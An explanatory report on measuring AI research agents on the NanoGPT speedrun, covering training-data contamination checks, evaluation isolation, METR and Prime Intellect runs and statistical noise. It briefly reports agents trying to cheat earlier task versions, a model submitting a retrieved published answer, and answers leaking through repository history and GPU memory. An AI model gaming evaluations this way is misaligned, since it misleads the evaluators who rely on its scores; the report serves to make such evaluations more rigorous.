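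If a person and an agent start from the same script, the difference between their scores reflects the work they did, apart from noise and differences in cost. Faisal notes, however, that the human completion times in the new suite are mostly estimates. These help place tasks on a scale of difficulty, but they can't replace human runs from the shared script. Evaluators who cite the suite as a human comparison should use the tasks that people attempted, and check that those people started from the same code as the agents.

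These optimization tasks also cover only one side of research, because their goals and measures are already chosen, and a fixed start doesn't change that. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new evaluations, and that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

When groups share a start, evaluators can also compare how quickly they reach a given result. In the fine-tuning pilot, where both groups worked on the same script, METR found that people with Fable 5 reached the other group's final result 1.8 times as fast. This ratio is easier to interpret than a percentage of a gap because it doesn't need a human record as a reference. It only works if the stronger group reaches the weaker group's final result, and it doesn't measure how much further the stronger group could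 go.

### When agents know the later records

Most fixed starts are old enough that a model may have read what came next. Some conclusions hold anyway.

If an agent that may remember the later records still can't match them, the evaluator has found a real weakness in implementation or testing. In the 2025 benchmark, agents given a description of the next record still recovered less than half of the speedup, so knowing an idea wasn't enough to make it work in a particular script, at least for those models. But a contaminated score isn't a strict upper limit on what the agent would score without the knowledge, because extra information can confuse a model. Record #12 depended on an attention library that o3-mini may not have known, and when the researchers added the library's documentation to the prompt, the model's score on that task fell from 0.10 to 0.06.

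High scores are harder to interpret, because an agent that closes 80 percent of a gap may have worked out the improvements itself or remembered them and got them running. The difference doesn't matter for some purposes, such as updating a company's training code, but it matters a great deal for forecasting new research, where the evaluator has to test what the model knew before the run. An agent that scores above 100 percent must have found something beyond the human reference, but none of Prime Intellect's agents scored that high.

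Knowledge of the later records also cancels out when the evaluator compares a model with itself. Kimi K3, for example, has memorized the same papers whether it runs in Prime Agent or Kimi Code. In a few runs, Prime Intellect varied only the reasoning effort of models such as Fable 5, and the higher settings often led to similar results. Anything Fable 5 had memorized was available to it from the first day, so the 284 steps it saved after that day took further experiments, even if some only confirmed memorized ideas.

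## Checking whether agents already know the later discoveries

Contamination is an agent's knowledge of what people found after its starting record. It can arise in four ways:

- the model's training data includes the later scripts, or the pull requests and posts that explain them
- the training data includes papers and discussions of the same ideas, which may never mention the speedrun
- the agent finds the later records during the run, on the internet or in files left on its machine
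- the developer trained the model on the speedrun itself.

In April 2026 METR distinguished direct contamination, which comes from the task's own public code, from indirect contamination, which comes from the research literature. An evaluator can avoid direct contamination by starting from the latest record, as long as nobody has already posted something better in an open pull request, but this doesn't prevent indirect contamination. For example, the attention library used in record #12 came out in August 2024, three months before the record. An agent that started from record #11 the day before record #12 was set could not have read record #12, but it might well have known the library.

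A running start doesn't remove the effect of training on the task either. Whatever record it starts from, a model that has practised on the speedrun may have learned which kinds of changes work in this code. In July 2026 METR noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had not disclosed whether they train on NanoGPT, and suggested measuring agents on several hard optimization problems instead of one. OpenAI does use the timed track as a test. According to Prime Intellect, the system card for GPT-5.6 Sol includes such runs. That isn't evidence that OpenAI trains on the track, but outsiders can't check whether it does.

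### METR's runs from record #12

METR originally started some of its agents from record #12, the five-minute script of 19 November 2024. All three models that METR discusses have a training cutoff (the date their training data ends) more than a year after that date.

| Model | Training cutoff | Signs that it knew later records |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | Made changes very similar to records #18, #22 and #24 |
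| Claude Opus 4.7 | January 2026 | Named later records when asked, and referred to known improvements during its run |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | Named later records when asked |

METR asked the two Claude models what the recent speedrun records were. Both could name some, such as the attention window warmup of record #13, the value embeddings of #14 and the logit soft-capping of #18. In its run, Opus 4.7 wrote that it would "apply known speedrun improvements" and began with value embeddings, which feed extra learned information about each token into the attention layers. It also switched the model's output layer to 8-bit arithmetic, the change behind record #19, and called this a known big speedup.

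GPT-5.5 never wrote that its changes came from memory, and METR could not determine whether they did. Record #18 lowered one setting from 30 to 15, a change an agent could also find by ordinary tuning. Three close matches in one run are stronger evidence of recall than one would be, but they don't prove it.

METR concluded that contamination probably improved the models' results in these runs by a lot, and left the runs out of its main evidence. It did not estimate the size of the effect. The effect could be large, because people cut the training time by about 40 percent in the eight weeks after record #12. The best agent starting from record #78 gained about 1.5 percent. That comparison can't isolate the effect of memory, though, because record #12 also leaves far more easy improvements to find.

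When METR asked in the same way about records after #78, no model showed any knowledge of them, not even Opus 4.8, whose cutoff is about two months later than record #78. METR therefore treated the agents' gains from #78 as genuine discoveries. That conclusion only covers the models METR asked. Record #78 is now nine months old, and the training data of a model with a cutoff in autumn 2026 could include later records and METR's description of what its agents changed.

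### Comparing the cutoff with the record dates

The easiest check is to compare the model's training cutoff with the date the next record first appeared publicly, usually in a pull request. If the cutoff is earlier, the training data can't include the record's code, provided that the developer's stated cutoff is right and covers every stage of training. The data may still include a paper that describes the underlying idea.

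A model whose training cutoff is later than a record, such as Opus 4.8, could have seen the record but didn't necessarily. Discussion of a record builds up over months, so a model's training data probably contains little about the last few weeks before its cutoff.

On benchmarks with many separate tasks, evaluators can also check whether models do better on tasks that people solved before the cutoff. Sehgal, Hou and colleagues (2026) did this in *FormulaCode* for agents that speed up scientific Python code. Their 957 tasks date from 2017 to 2025, and they found that leaked solutions had minimal effect on the four models they tested. *DDBench* (2026), a benchmark for repairing distributed systems, reports a correlation of only −0.109 between the date of the human fix and the agents' pass rate.

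The result in *Agentic Harness for Real-World Compilers* (2026) is harder to interpret. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro repaired compiler bugs that people fixed after the model's release at least as well as those fixed earlier. However, the newer set contained few medium and hard bugs, and expert reviewers rejected every test-passing repair from one of the two harnesses. Comparing tasks by date works only if the old and new ones are equally difficult.

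The speedrun fails that condition, because later records are harder to reproduce and each builds on the ones before it. A lower score on records set after an agent's cutoff could therefore come from either difficulty or lack of memory. The small effects on the other benchmarks don't carry over to the speedrun. Those benchmarks draw on many fixes that few people discussed, whereas the speedrun is one well-known repository with a numbered history of what worked.

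### Asking the model

A memorization probe is a direct question to the model about records set after the starting one. A correct, detailed answer shows that the model knows those records, but a failure to answer is much weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the model may know something that the question didn't bring out.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a much more persistent probe. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real software problems, each with a known human fix. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the problem, the fix and the tests, and let it question another model for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 could change its approach after every answer and write the opening words of the other model's reply. A separate model checked that GPT-5 had not given the solution away.

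The probe found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had all memorized some of the material. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a fix from the problem's identifier alone. Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word after a prompt pointed it to the right issue. A single question about recent records might miss knowledge that takes such a prompt to bring out.

A model that can't recall a record by number may still reproduce the change when it sees the code that the change improves. An evaluator can test for this by showing the model the starting script and asking for the next improvements without letting it run any experiments. The evaluator should also ask an older model whose training cutoff came before the later records. If only the newer model proposes the change that set the next record, memory is a likely explanation, although the newer model may just be better.

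Every probe also needs a control. METR's question elicited records #13, #14 and #18, so it works for records that people had discussed for a year or more. A more demanding control would ask Opus 4.8 about the records just before #78, which are inside its training period and almost as recent as the ones being tested. If the model can't name those, its failure to name record #79 is only weak evidence that it doesn't know that record.

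An agent may also know a record without benefiting from it. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) tested whether models could produce a published formula from a description of its variables, before seeing any data. Models more often matched the published formula when it was well known, and more often beat it on the other tasks. For example, GPT-5.5 recalled the standard formula for gravity at the Earth's surface and tied with it. On a chiller-efficiency task, it fitted a new formula that beat the published one.

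### Searching transcripts and comparing code

A run's transcript can show where an idea came from. An evaluator should search it for record numbers, contributors' names, the names of later techniques, and words such as "known". This search would have caught Opus 4.7. OpenAI found a similar case when GPT-5.2 solved a problem whose tests required a parameter missing from the description. In its reasoning, the model recalled roughly which version of the software had introduced the parameter.

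Searching an agent's transcript can reveal only what the agent writes down. *DistDebug-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for diagnosing bugs in distributed systems, automatically scans the agent's visible reasoning and tool use for the identifiers of the original bug reports. The researchers discard and rerun any attempt with a match. They acknowledge that the scan can't detect when an agent recalls a bug without writing its identifier, and they use separate probes for that.

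Rerunning flagged attempts has another drawback when the agent's knowledge comes from training, because the new attempt uses a model with the same knowledge. Rerunning may then just select runs in which the agent didn't mention its source. It makes more sense when the agent looked something up and the evaluator has since removed access to that source.

Comparing the agent's code with later records can catch recall that the transcript doesn't mention. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* includes a measure that evaluators could use for this, although the researchers designed it to measure how well agents reproduce a record. A code model turns each script into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the measure compares distances between them:

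distance recovered = 1 − *d*(agent, next) / *d*(start, next)

Here *d* is the distance between two embeddings. A score of 1 means the agent's script has the same embedding as the next human record, and 0 means it is no closer to that record than the starting script was. If the agent starts from a record as old as #12, the comparison should cover all the later records, since the agent could skip #13 and implement #19.

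Similar code can also have innocent explanations. Almost every model in Prime Intellect's August runs found the same ideas, even without internet access. Agents that know the same literature and work on the same script will often make the same change.

Matching details that have no effect on the result are better evidence of recall than a matching idea. If an agent reproduces a contributor's variable names, an odd constant or the wording of a comment, it has probably seen the code. A complete change that appears early, with its final settings and no failed attempts, is also suspicious. But a model can restate a remembered idea in its own code, so low similarity doesn't rule out recall. Similarity is still useful for choosing which runs to read. In *DDBench*, 53 of the 204 successful repairs were close enough to the human fix that the researchers went back and read how the agent had reached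 them.

### Closing off the network and the repository

Unlike the other checks, isolation prevents contamination during the run instead of looking for it afterwards. It matters most when the answers are public. *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025) reports that models with web search scored significantly higher on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, when they retrieved a public copy that included the answers. In one case, a model compared its wrong answer with the published one and submitted the published one.

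Access can also make a comparison between agents unfair. In Prime Intellect's May runs, both agents could read the speedrun's open pull requests, but neither reliably checked for new ones after starting. Claude Code stopped working at one point, and after staff restarted it, it looked up the latest pull requests and found Contra-Muon, a new variant of the Muon optimizer. Prime Intellect considered this an unfair advantage over OpenAI's Codex, which had kept running.

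Cutting off the internet, as Prime Intellect did in August, avoids this problem. A less strict option is to filter the search. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) gave agents research problems from 2025 papers with the papers' own methods removed. It let them search the web only for material from before October 2024 and blocked 160 addresses where the papers or their code appeared. Filtering is closer to how people work, but the evaluator has to find every copy.

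An agent without network access can still find the answers if they are already on its machine. Git, the software that stores the speedrun's code, keeps the project's whole history. An evaluator who copies the repository and resets it to record #12 may leave every later record in that history, where the agent can read it. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) documents this problem in SWE-Bench-Pro, another set of software tasks. The benchmark's public containers still held later versions of the code, and adding instructions about git to the prompt raised the scores of all four Qwen models tested. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench-Pro in February because models had memorized less of it, so a benchmark that is less affected by memorization can still leave answers in its files. *DistDebug-Bench* removed every version of the code later than the one the agent starts from.

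An agent can also find answers left in the computer's memory. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that KernelBench, a benchmark for writing fast GPU routines, left the correct results in GPU memory, where an agent's code could get them by reading beyond its own part of the memory. The paper recommends clearing everything left over from earlier tasks, keeping the answers where the agent can't reach them, and freezing the environment. For the speedrun, this means giving the agent a copy of the starting script without the repository's history, on a machine that holds no scripts or compiled routines from later records. These steps don't change what the model learned in training.

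### How contamination distorts rankings

Contamination can change how agents rank as well as raise their scores, because newer models have usually been trained on more of the record history. If all models had been trained on the same later records, every score would rise but the order might stay the same. Suppose two agents start from record #12, at about 302 seconds. One has training data up to mid-September 2025, when the record was 157.5 seconds, and that data could include changes that cut the time by 48 percent. The other has data up to the end of March 2026, after record #78, which could include changes that cut it by 72 percent. The second agent could score much higher without being any better at research.

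The error favours newer models, so it also looks like progress. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores for this reason. The best score had risen from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, and OpenAI concluded that such gains increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. Part of the problem was that many tests checked for requirements missing from the problem descriptions, which memory helped models guess. The speedrun states its target openly, so memory helps instead by shortening the search for changes that work.

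Evaluators can't correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount from the newer model's score, because models differ in how well they use what they know. In *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, a pseudocode description of the next record helped o3-mini considerably, while DeepSeek-R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none. Garikaparthi and colleagues told a GPT-5 agent the main idea of each paper it was trying to match. On one problem, the agent understood the idea and planned around it, but its code never produced any of the data the method needed, and it scored under 2 percent of the published result. An agent that was better at programming would have gained much more from the same hint. Newer models usually know more and are also better at implementing ideas, which makes the distortion larger.

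*GSO* (2025), a benchmark for optimizing software, argues that a model that substantially outperforms the human solution has shown it can generalize, whatever it saw in training. Sehgal and colleagues define an agent's advantage as its speedup minus the human expert's, so an agent that repeats the expert's solution gets zero.

This argument works when the human solution is the best one known. It doesn't rule out memorization for scores below that level, where most scores fall. All the agents in *FormulaCode* had a negative advantage, so a memorized expert solution would have improved their results. The argument is even weaker for a fixed start that many later records have surpassed. An agent that starts from record #12 and is scored against record #20 can far exceed the human reference by remembering record #50. Only a result better than every record the model could have seen rules out recall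 of a complete solution.

### Recall as a research skill

One reply is that using known methods is a large part of research, so an evaluation shouldn't penalize it. The speedrun's history supports this, since by METR's count imported ideas contributed more to the speedup than invented ones. The people who imported them had to know the literature, choose a method and make it work in the script. An agent that does the same is doing useful work, and indirect contamination is mostly this kind of knowledge.

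Direct contamination gives the agent more than a paper describing a method that might help, because a later record shows that a particular change did help in this code, often with the right settings. One contributor told METR that record #58 came from about three days of trying some 30 ideas, most of which failed. An agent that remembers the record can skip those failures. METR roughly estimates that an invented improvement takes people about eight times as much work per percent of speedup as an imported one. An agent that starts from an old record and recalls later inventions gets them for something like the work of an import, so it looks far more productive than it would be where nobody has found the next step yet.

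If the goal is to measure how well agents apply known methods, it is better to give every agent a description of the later records, as the 2025 speedrun benchmark does with its hints. Differences in score then depend much less on which agents already knew the ideas, though a model that has memorized the actual code keeps some advantage.

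## Running agents from the current record

An agent that starts from the newest record has no later record to recall. However, this design requires more work from the evaluator than a fixed start does, because the time to beat depends on the machine and someone can set a new record while the agent is still working.

### The procedure

1. Choose a date and take the fastest accepted record on that date. Check the open pull requests as well, since someone may already have posted a faster version.
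2. Run the record's unchanged code many times on the machines the agent will use. The mean time is the baseline, *B*.
3. Run the agent with a set budget, and decide beforehand whether it may read records that appear during the run.
4. Time the agent's final script on the same machines to get its mean, *A*. The gain is 1 − *A*/*B*.
5. Look up the record again when the run ends, and test whether the agent's changes improve that one too.

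Identifying the current record can take some judgement. Brunborg's post from October 2026 reports a time of 6.7 seconds, compared with about 80 seconds for record #78. An evaluator starting now has to decide whether the 6.7-second result meets the track's rules, because its script would give an agent a very different starting point from record #78's.

The second step matters because published times don't carry over from one machine to another. For the same reason, the speedrun itself updates its record using the difference between the old and new code's times on the same machine. METR gives an example from a recent pull request. The official record was 86.10 seconds, but the contributor measured the same code at 86.74 seconds. The new version took 86.22 seconds on that machine, which was slower than the official record but 0.52 seconds faster than the old code. The maintainer checked this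 difference and subtracted it from the official time, so the new record became 85.58 seconds.

*modded nanoGPT WR* reports a larger discrepancy. The record's official time was about 81.8 seconds, but the baseline took 80.4 seconds on a server with H200 GPUs and 85.9 seconds on a rented server with H100s. If an evaluator compared an agent's time with the official one without rerunning the record, an agent that changed nothing would appear to have made training 1.7 percent faster on the first server and 5 percent slower on the second. The paper's own improvement over the baseline varied much less, from 0.55 seconds on one machine to 0.69 on the other.

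The evaluator's changes to the code can also affect the time. METR split the record's script into a file that the agent could edit and protected files that held the timer and the loss calculation. The agent's model had to return its raw predictions, and the protected code computed the loss from them. Another check confirmed that the model was untrained when the timer started. METR added these protections after agents tried to cheat on earlier versions of the task. An evaluator who restructures a record in this way should time the restructured version and use that time as the baseline.

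### METR's runs from record #78

METR's July 2026 study shows what agents could gain close to the frontier. Six models each had one run starting from record #78, which was slightly slower in METR's reproduction than its official time of 85.56 seconds.

After re-validation, Claude Opus 4.8's gain was about 1.5 percent and GPT-5.5's about 1 percent, which METR equates with one or two human contributions. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 also appeared to improve in their logs, but the gains disappeared when METR timed their final scripts again. The older models stopped improving after spending little, while the newer ones kept finding small gains after spending thousands of dollars.

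METR had given earlier agents a single server. With four servers and tools for running experiments in parallel, agents waited less and spent their model budget about twice as fast. METR's staff also had the informal impression that the agents tried slightly more ambitious experiments. The extra hardware was expensive, though, and METR thinks the agents used it inefficiently. A cheaper harness would reach the same results, but METR doubts it would raise the largest gain.

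By July, record #78 was no longer the current record. In *the era of (auto) research*, a talk given on 1 July, Bakouch (2026) reported that the timed track had reached 84 records and a time of 1.32 minutes, or about 79 seconds. People had cut the time of record #78 by about 7 percent, and Opus 4.8's improvement was roughly a fifth as large. Although the models showed no knowledge of the later records, some of their changes may duplicate changes people had already found. METR would have had to add the models' changes to the July record and time it again to claim an improvement on it.

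METR asked the speedrun's maintainer which changes were good enough to merge into the shared code. The table leaves out a memory fix by Opus 4.8 that had no effect on the time.

| Model | Change | Estimated gain | Maintainer's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Shorter schedule, with a larger share for the last stage | 0.6–0.8% | Merge, good optimization |
| Opus 4.8 | Narrower short attention window in the last stage | 0.6% | Merge, less general |
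| Opus 4.8 | Train past the end of the schedule until the loss hits the target | 0.55% | Reject, brittle |
| Opus 4.8 | Wider attention window in the extra steps after the schedule | 0.1% | Merge, less general |
| GPT-5.5 | Average the output layer's weights for the final loss check | 0.5% | Merge, good optimization |
| GPT-5.5 | Stop updating the feed-forward layers just before the target | 0.5% | Reject, brittle |
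| GPT-5.5 | Faster loading of training text | 0.4% | Merge, good optimization |
| GPT-5.5 | Stop updating some small parameters for the last 40 or so steps | 0.1–0.2% | Merge, less general |
| GPT-5.5 | More extra steps at the final learning rate | 0.1% | Merge, less general |

Most of Opus 4.8's validated gain came from the shorter schedule. The record's script trains in three stages of equal length, and the last one uses the longest passages of text. Opus 4.8 cut the schedule from 1,450 to 1,390 steps and raised the last stage's share from 33 to 38 percent, and the trained model then reached the target about 60 steps earlier. Opus 4.8 had to divide the steps better to make up for the ones it removed. When the Yale students cut 30 steps from a slightly later record and changed nothing else, the mean loss rose to 3.283 and missed the target.

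GPT-5.5 found its data-loading change by checking its logs for how long each training step took. It rewrote how the script prepares text and passes it to the GPUs. The maintainer called this change the "coolest one" of the batch. METR notes that human contributors often make this kind of systems improvement.

The maintainer would merge roughly 70 percent of the ideas. Those ideas account for only about 60 percent of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50 percent of GPT-5.5's, because the rejected changes were among the larger ones. Without the rejected changes, the gains are around 0.9 and 0.5 percent, respectively. The maintainer described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought it would help little with other models. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of the script, most of which combined different values of the same few settings.

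This was one person's opinion of two runs, with no human submissions mixed in for comparison. METR acknowledges that large gains have become hard for everyone to find, so the same reviewer might not consider recent human records much more general. The verdicts are still useful because a merged change also has to work for the next contributor, and a score on the evaluator's machine doesn't test that.

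### Prime Intellect's agents and the moving human record

METR's study kept the starting point fixed while people made further progress. Prime Intellect's spring 2026 experiment on the optimizer track let agents catch up with that progress by allowing them to read the track's past records and open pull requests at any time. Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5 worked for about two weeks on the company's idle GPUs. Together they used about 14,000 H200-hours on roughly 10,000 training runs.

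Bakouch, who works at Prime Intellect, gives the starting point as the track's Muon baseline of 3,500 steps. Prime Intellect stopped and restarted the agents several times, with more to build on each time:

| Session | What the agents could build on | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | The baseline and public work | 3,100 | 3,296 |
| First, after a handoff | Each other's notes on promising directions | not listed | 3,205 |
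| Novelty | Only ideas that passed a novelty check | no improvement | no improvement |
| Second | Results and notes from all earlier sessions | 3,040 | 3,037 |
| Third | The newest human records as well | 2,930 | 2,950 |

The best human result at the end was 2,990 steps. Codex saved 87 steps in the third session, but the first 47 only brought it level with that record. It therefore beat the record by 40 steps, or 1.3 percent, while Claude Code beat it by 60 steps, or 2 percent.

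Part of Claude Code's lead came from removing components. Prime Intellect had the agents take out one component at a time and check whether it was still needed. This pruning, along with some retuning, saved about 20 steps in Claude Code's final recipe, because several components were making the result worse. The agents rarely pruned unprompted. A recipe that many people have extended is likely to contain components that no longer help, so anyone running agents from a current record should ask them to prune it or check how much of the gain comes from pruning.

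Prime Intellect concluded that the agents were good at searching settings and combining methods, but needed new human records to keep improving. The results fit this conclusion, since both agents stalled when limited to novel ideas and made clear progress once they had new human work. Even Claude Code's 3,100-step result in the first session used Contra-Muon, which it had found in a contributor's pull request.

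But no agent continued without the new records over the same period, so the experiment can't show how much slower progress would have been without them. The novelty check was also harsher than isolation, because it ruled out combining known methods, which the agents did best. And the conclusion may apply only to those models. In August, Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps without network access, 204 fewer than Claude Code in the spring. It didn't need to read new records during the run, although its training data may have included methods people had published by then.

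Prime Intellect's staff also helped the agents, intervening around 100 times. Most interventions were only to check what an agent was doing, but staff also stepped in when an agent broke the rules, spent too long on one method or needed a restart. One early intervention made a large difference by clarifying that the goal was to keep lowering the record, not just to beat 3,500 steps. Claude Code repeatedly said it had run out of ideas and waited for instructions, losing about 22 hours in the first session alone. Codex almost never stopped, but it could spend hours on the same few settings.

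### GPT-5.5 with and without human records

Both the spring experiment and the August study ran GPT-5.5 in Codex. In the spring it reached 2,950 steps. In August, without network access, it went from 3,290 to 3,234. The two experiments differed in many other ways, so the difference of 284 steps between their final results can't be attributed to access to human work alone.

| | Spring 2026 | August 2026 |
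|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 3,500 steps | 3,290 steps |
| Best result | 2,950 steps | 3,234 steps |
| Outside information | Past records, pull requests, Claude Code's results | None |
| Time | Several sessions over about two weeks | 1.1 days |
| Computing | A share of about 14,000 H200-hours | About 210 H200-hours |
| Experiments | A share of about 10,000 | 185 |
| Human involvement | A share of about 100 interventions | An automatic prompt to continue |
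| Acceptance | Agents could choose how many samples to submit | Eight fixed seeds with a mean loss below 3.27859 |

The stricter acceptance test in Prime Intellect's August study probably explains only a small part of the difference. The test added 40 steps to the human baseline, and if it also added 40 to Codex's spring result, that result would still be 244 steps ahead. Differences in time and computing could explain much more. Codex ran many times more experiments in the spring, and the August design continued only the most promising runs after the first day.

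The spring results on their own are more informative. Before the handoff, when it made little use of the public code, Codex saved 204 steps and reached 3,296, almost exactly where the August script began. It saved another 346 steps after the handoff, when it received first Claude Code's notes, then the combined results of earlier sessions, and finally the new human records. More than half of its progress came after it could build on others' work, though by then it had also had more time and run more experiments. Much of the borrowed work came from another agent, so the 346 steps don't measure what human records contributed.

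A controlled comparison would give the same model the same script, budget and acceptance test, and vary only what the model can read. In July Bakouch described plans for such a benchmark, with three levels of access: no outside information, research papers only, or papers, the web and the latest human records. In early runs on the optimizer track, Claude found a paper that no other model had found, and that paper led to the best result. The August study covered only the level with no outside information.

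### Other gains over existing solutions

Developers have also reported agents improving on existing solutions outside the speedrun. Cunningham and Shetty collected several cases up to spring 2026. Besides speeding up a routine for training Gemini by 23 percent, Google's AlphaEvolve found a better way to schedule jobs, which recovered 0.7 percent of the company's worldwide computing capacity. TTT-Discover, a method that keeps training a model while it works on a problem, produced a GPU routine for the protein-structure program AlphaFold that was over 15 percent faster than the best human versions. The engineers who had set that task called the result "legit". They thought its strategy was similar to that of the best human solutions but better executed.

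Karpathy's autoresearch agent made its 11 percent gain on code that Karpathy had already tuned by hand. Karpathy said the agent's adjustments were real and added up, but did not consider them groundbreaking research. They included new optimizer constants and an extra scaling factor in the attention layers. The agent also changed the random seed, which can lower the loss in one run without improving the method.

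These percentages are much larger than METR's 1 to 1.5 percent, but they measure different things. The 23 percent applies to one routine, so its effect on a whole training run depends on how much of the run that routine takes. If it takes 5 percent of the run, making it 23 percent faster shortens the run by about 1 percent. There had probably also been less competition to improve Karpathy's code than record #78, so more easy improvements may have remained.

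The cases show that agents can beat the best solution available to them, sometimes on code that experts have worked on for a long time. They are weak evidence of how often this happens, because developers have much more reason to publish a success than a failed run. A reader who sees three companies announce improvements can't tell whether only three tried and all succeeded, or 30 tried and one in ten succeeded.

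Selection also makes published gains larger than typical ones. A developer who tries an agent on 20 routines will tend to write about the one with the largest speedup, which may have been the one that people had optimized least. If the measurements are noisy, the largest result is also more likely to be partly luck. A reader who averages the published gains will therefore expect too much from the next run, even if every result is correct.

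METR (2026) pointed out that the speedrun's history has the same bias, for both people and agents. Evaluators can use that history to compare the kinds of changes agents and people made, but not their success rates.

The remedy is to publish every run, including those that gained nothing. METR reported results for all six models. If it had announced only the best result, Opus 4.8's 1.5 percent, readers wouldn't know that two of the models made no real progress. Prime Intellect published the ideas from its failed novelty session along with its other logs.

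People can also report their failed attempts. *modded nanoGPT WR* lists many of the methods its student authors abandoned before their 0.6-second improvement. About a third of their ideas failed in the first test run. Several others made each training step faster, but recompiling the model used up the time saved. With such a list, an evaluator can see how much of an agent's failure rate is normal for the task.

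### How much a small gain says about ability

A gain of 1 or 1.5 percent is normal at this stage of the speedrun. The median record improves on the previous one by 1.2 percent, and the students' submission improved the record by about 0.7 percent. By that standard, Opus 4.8 did as well in five days as a person who sets a record, but it had far more hardware. The contributors METR interviewed ran most of their experiments on a single GPU.

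The task also limits what an agent can gain. The students tried several newer optimizers that keep long-running averages, and concluded that these need more than the roughly 1,500 steps the speedrun allows. An agent that proposed one of them would score zero, even if the idea worked well in longer training. Replacing an existing component is also hard, because people have spent months tuning it together with the others. The students succeeded by adding something new that left the rest of the recipe unchanged. An agent that keeps adjusting existing settings may therefore gain little even if it works carefully, and its score won't show whether it could have found a better idea on a task that people had optimized less.

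A run with no gain is even weaker evidence, and METR ran each model only once. GPT-5's failure is believable because it was an older model and stopped improving early, but one failed run can't show whether a model never succeeds or succeeds a third of the time. For the same reason, the half-point difference between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 isn't enough to rank them.

An evaluator also cannot assume that gains will grow in proportion to the budget. METR found that, for the newer models, each doubling of spending added a roughly similar improvement. If that pattern continues, a run that gains 1.5 percent for $10,000 would gain much less than 3 percent for $20,000.

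A confirmed gain shows that the agent can make progress without a known answer to copy. The change is also useful if the maintainer would merge it. But a gain doesn't show that the agent can invent methods, since the best changes in METR's runs were a better schedule, a weight average and faster data loading. Someone has to read the changes to judge inventiveness, because a new kind of attention layer and a lucky combination of settings can both save half a second.

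METR concluded in July that autonomous agents had so far had minimal effect on progress in the speedrun. Its runs supported this, but the newest models in them were Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. On the optimizer track in August, Fable 5 saved 280 steps in its first 24 hours, compared with 110 for Opus 4.8. A current model would probably also gain more than 1.5 percent starting from record #78. The August results can't show how much more, because those agents started from a baseline with hundreds of known steps left to save.

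## Telling a real gain from noise and brittle tuning

Most gains claimed near the frontier are small enough that luck could explain them. The gains that METR confirmed from record #78, about 1 and 1.5 percent, are not much larger than the difference between two runs of an unchanged script. On Brunborg's list, 24 of the 25 records from #22 to #46 gained between 0.2 and 2.9 percent. An evaluator who starts agents from an early record rarely faces this problem. In the *Modded-NanoGPT* history, eight of the first eleven improvements cut the training time by 10 to 32 percent. Large gains can still turn up late. Brunborg's own result cut the time from 39.9 to 6.7 seconds, an 83 percent reduction that is clear without a statistical test.

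### How much identical runs differ

Running the same script twice gives slightly different times and losses. *modded nanoGPT WR* reports ten runs of a recent record on one server. The standard deviation was 0.105 seconds (0.13 percent) for training time and 0.00145 for loss. The variation in loss matters more, because contributors can trade loss for time. Cutting 30 steps from the schedule and changing nothing else shortened training by 1.64 seconds and raised the mean loss by 0.00375. At that rate, 0.00145 of loss corresponds to about 0.63 seconds, or 0.8 percent of the training time.

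To detect a gain, an evaluator needs roughly this many runs:

n ≈ 16(σ/δ)²

where

- n is the number of runs of each version, old and new;
- σ is the standard deviation between runs of the same version;
- δ is the true gain, in the same unit as σ.

The 16 comes from 2(1.96 + 0.84)² ≈ 15.7. With this many runs, a test at the 5 percent significance level detects a real gain of size δ four times out of five (80 percent power). If the two versions are equally good, it gives a false positive one time in twenty.

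| True gain | Runs per version if σ is 0.5% | Runs per version if σ is 0.8% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | 4 | 10 |
| 0.5% | 16 | 41 |
| 0.2% | 100 | 256 |

The formula is slightly optimistic for very small samples because the evaluator also has to estimate σ from the same few runs, so five or six runs are safer than four.

Two hundred runs of record #78's script take almost five hours on one server, not counting compilation. That is practical for an evaluator checking a final claim, but not for an agent testing several hundred ideas. When an idea survived a first run, the students usually tested it with eight runs, and they considered effects below about one standard deviation undetectable. By the formula, eight runs per version have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 1.4 standard deviations, but only about an even chance of detecting an effect of one standard deviation.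 A person or agent who screens ideas this way will discard many real improvements of a few tenths of a percent.

Agents can learn more from the same number of runs by comparing two versions on the same random seed. In 42 of Prime Intellect's August runs, the agent discovered without a hint that the loss varies much less between repeats of a script on one seed than between seeds. It still varies a little because GPUs are not deterministic. If sharing a seed halves σ, the agent needs a quarter as many runs. However, a change may suit one seed by chance, so the agent still needs to test the better version on other seeds.

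*SERA* (2026) deals with the same problem in research on coding agents, where a typical improvement is 1 to 3 percent. It covers 78 experimental conditions with three seeds each and reports that many published gains fall within one standard deviation of the noise. In several experiments, different seeds led to opposite conclusions about which method was best. The paper recommends using at least three seeds and treating any result with a signal-to-noise ratio below 2 as preliminary.

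More runs don't correct a biased comparison. In the May experiment, Prime Intellect saw Codex stop some runs before the learning rate had finished falling. According to *modded nanoGPT WR*, whether a script meets the speedrun's target depends almost entirely on the last 200 steps, so losses from unfinished runs can rank two versions in the wrong order. Bugs also cause bias. The students required every new component to leave the model's output at step 0 numerically identical to the record's, usually by setting the component's initial weights to zero. A coding error would then show up before training began.

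### The best of many noisy scores

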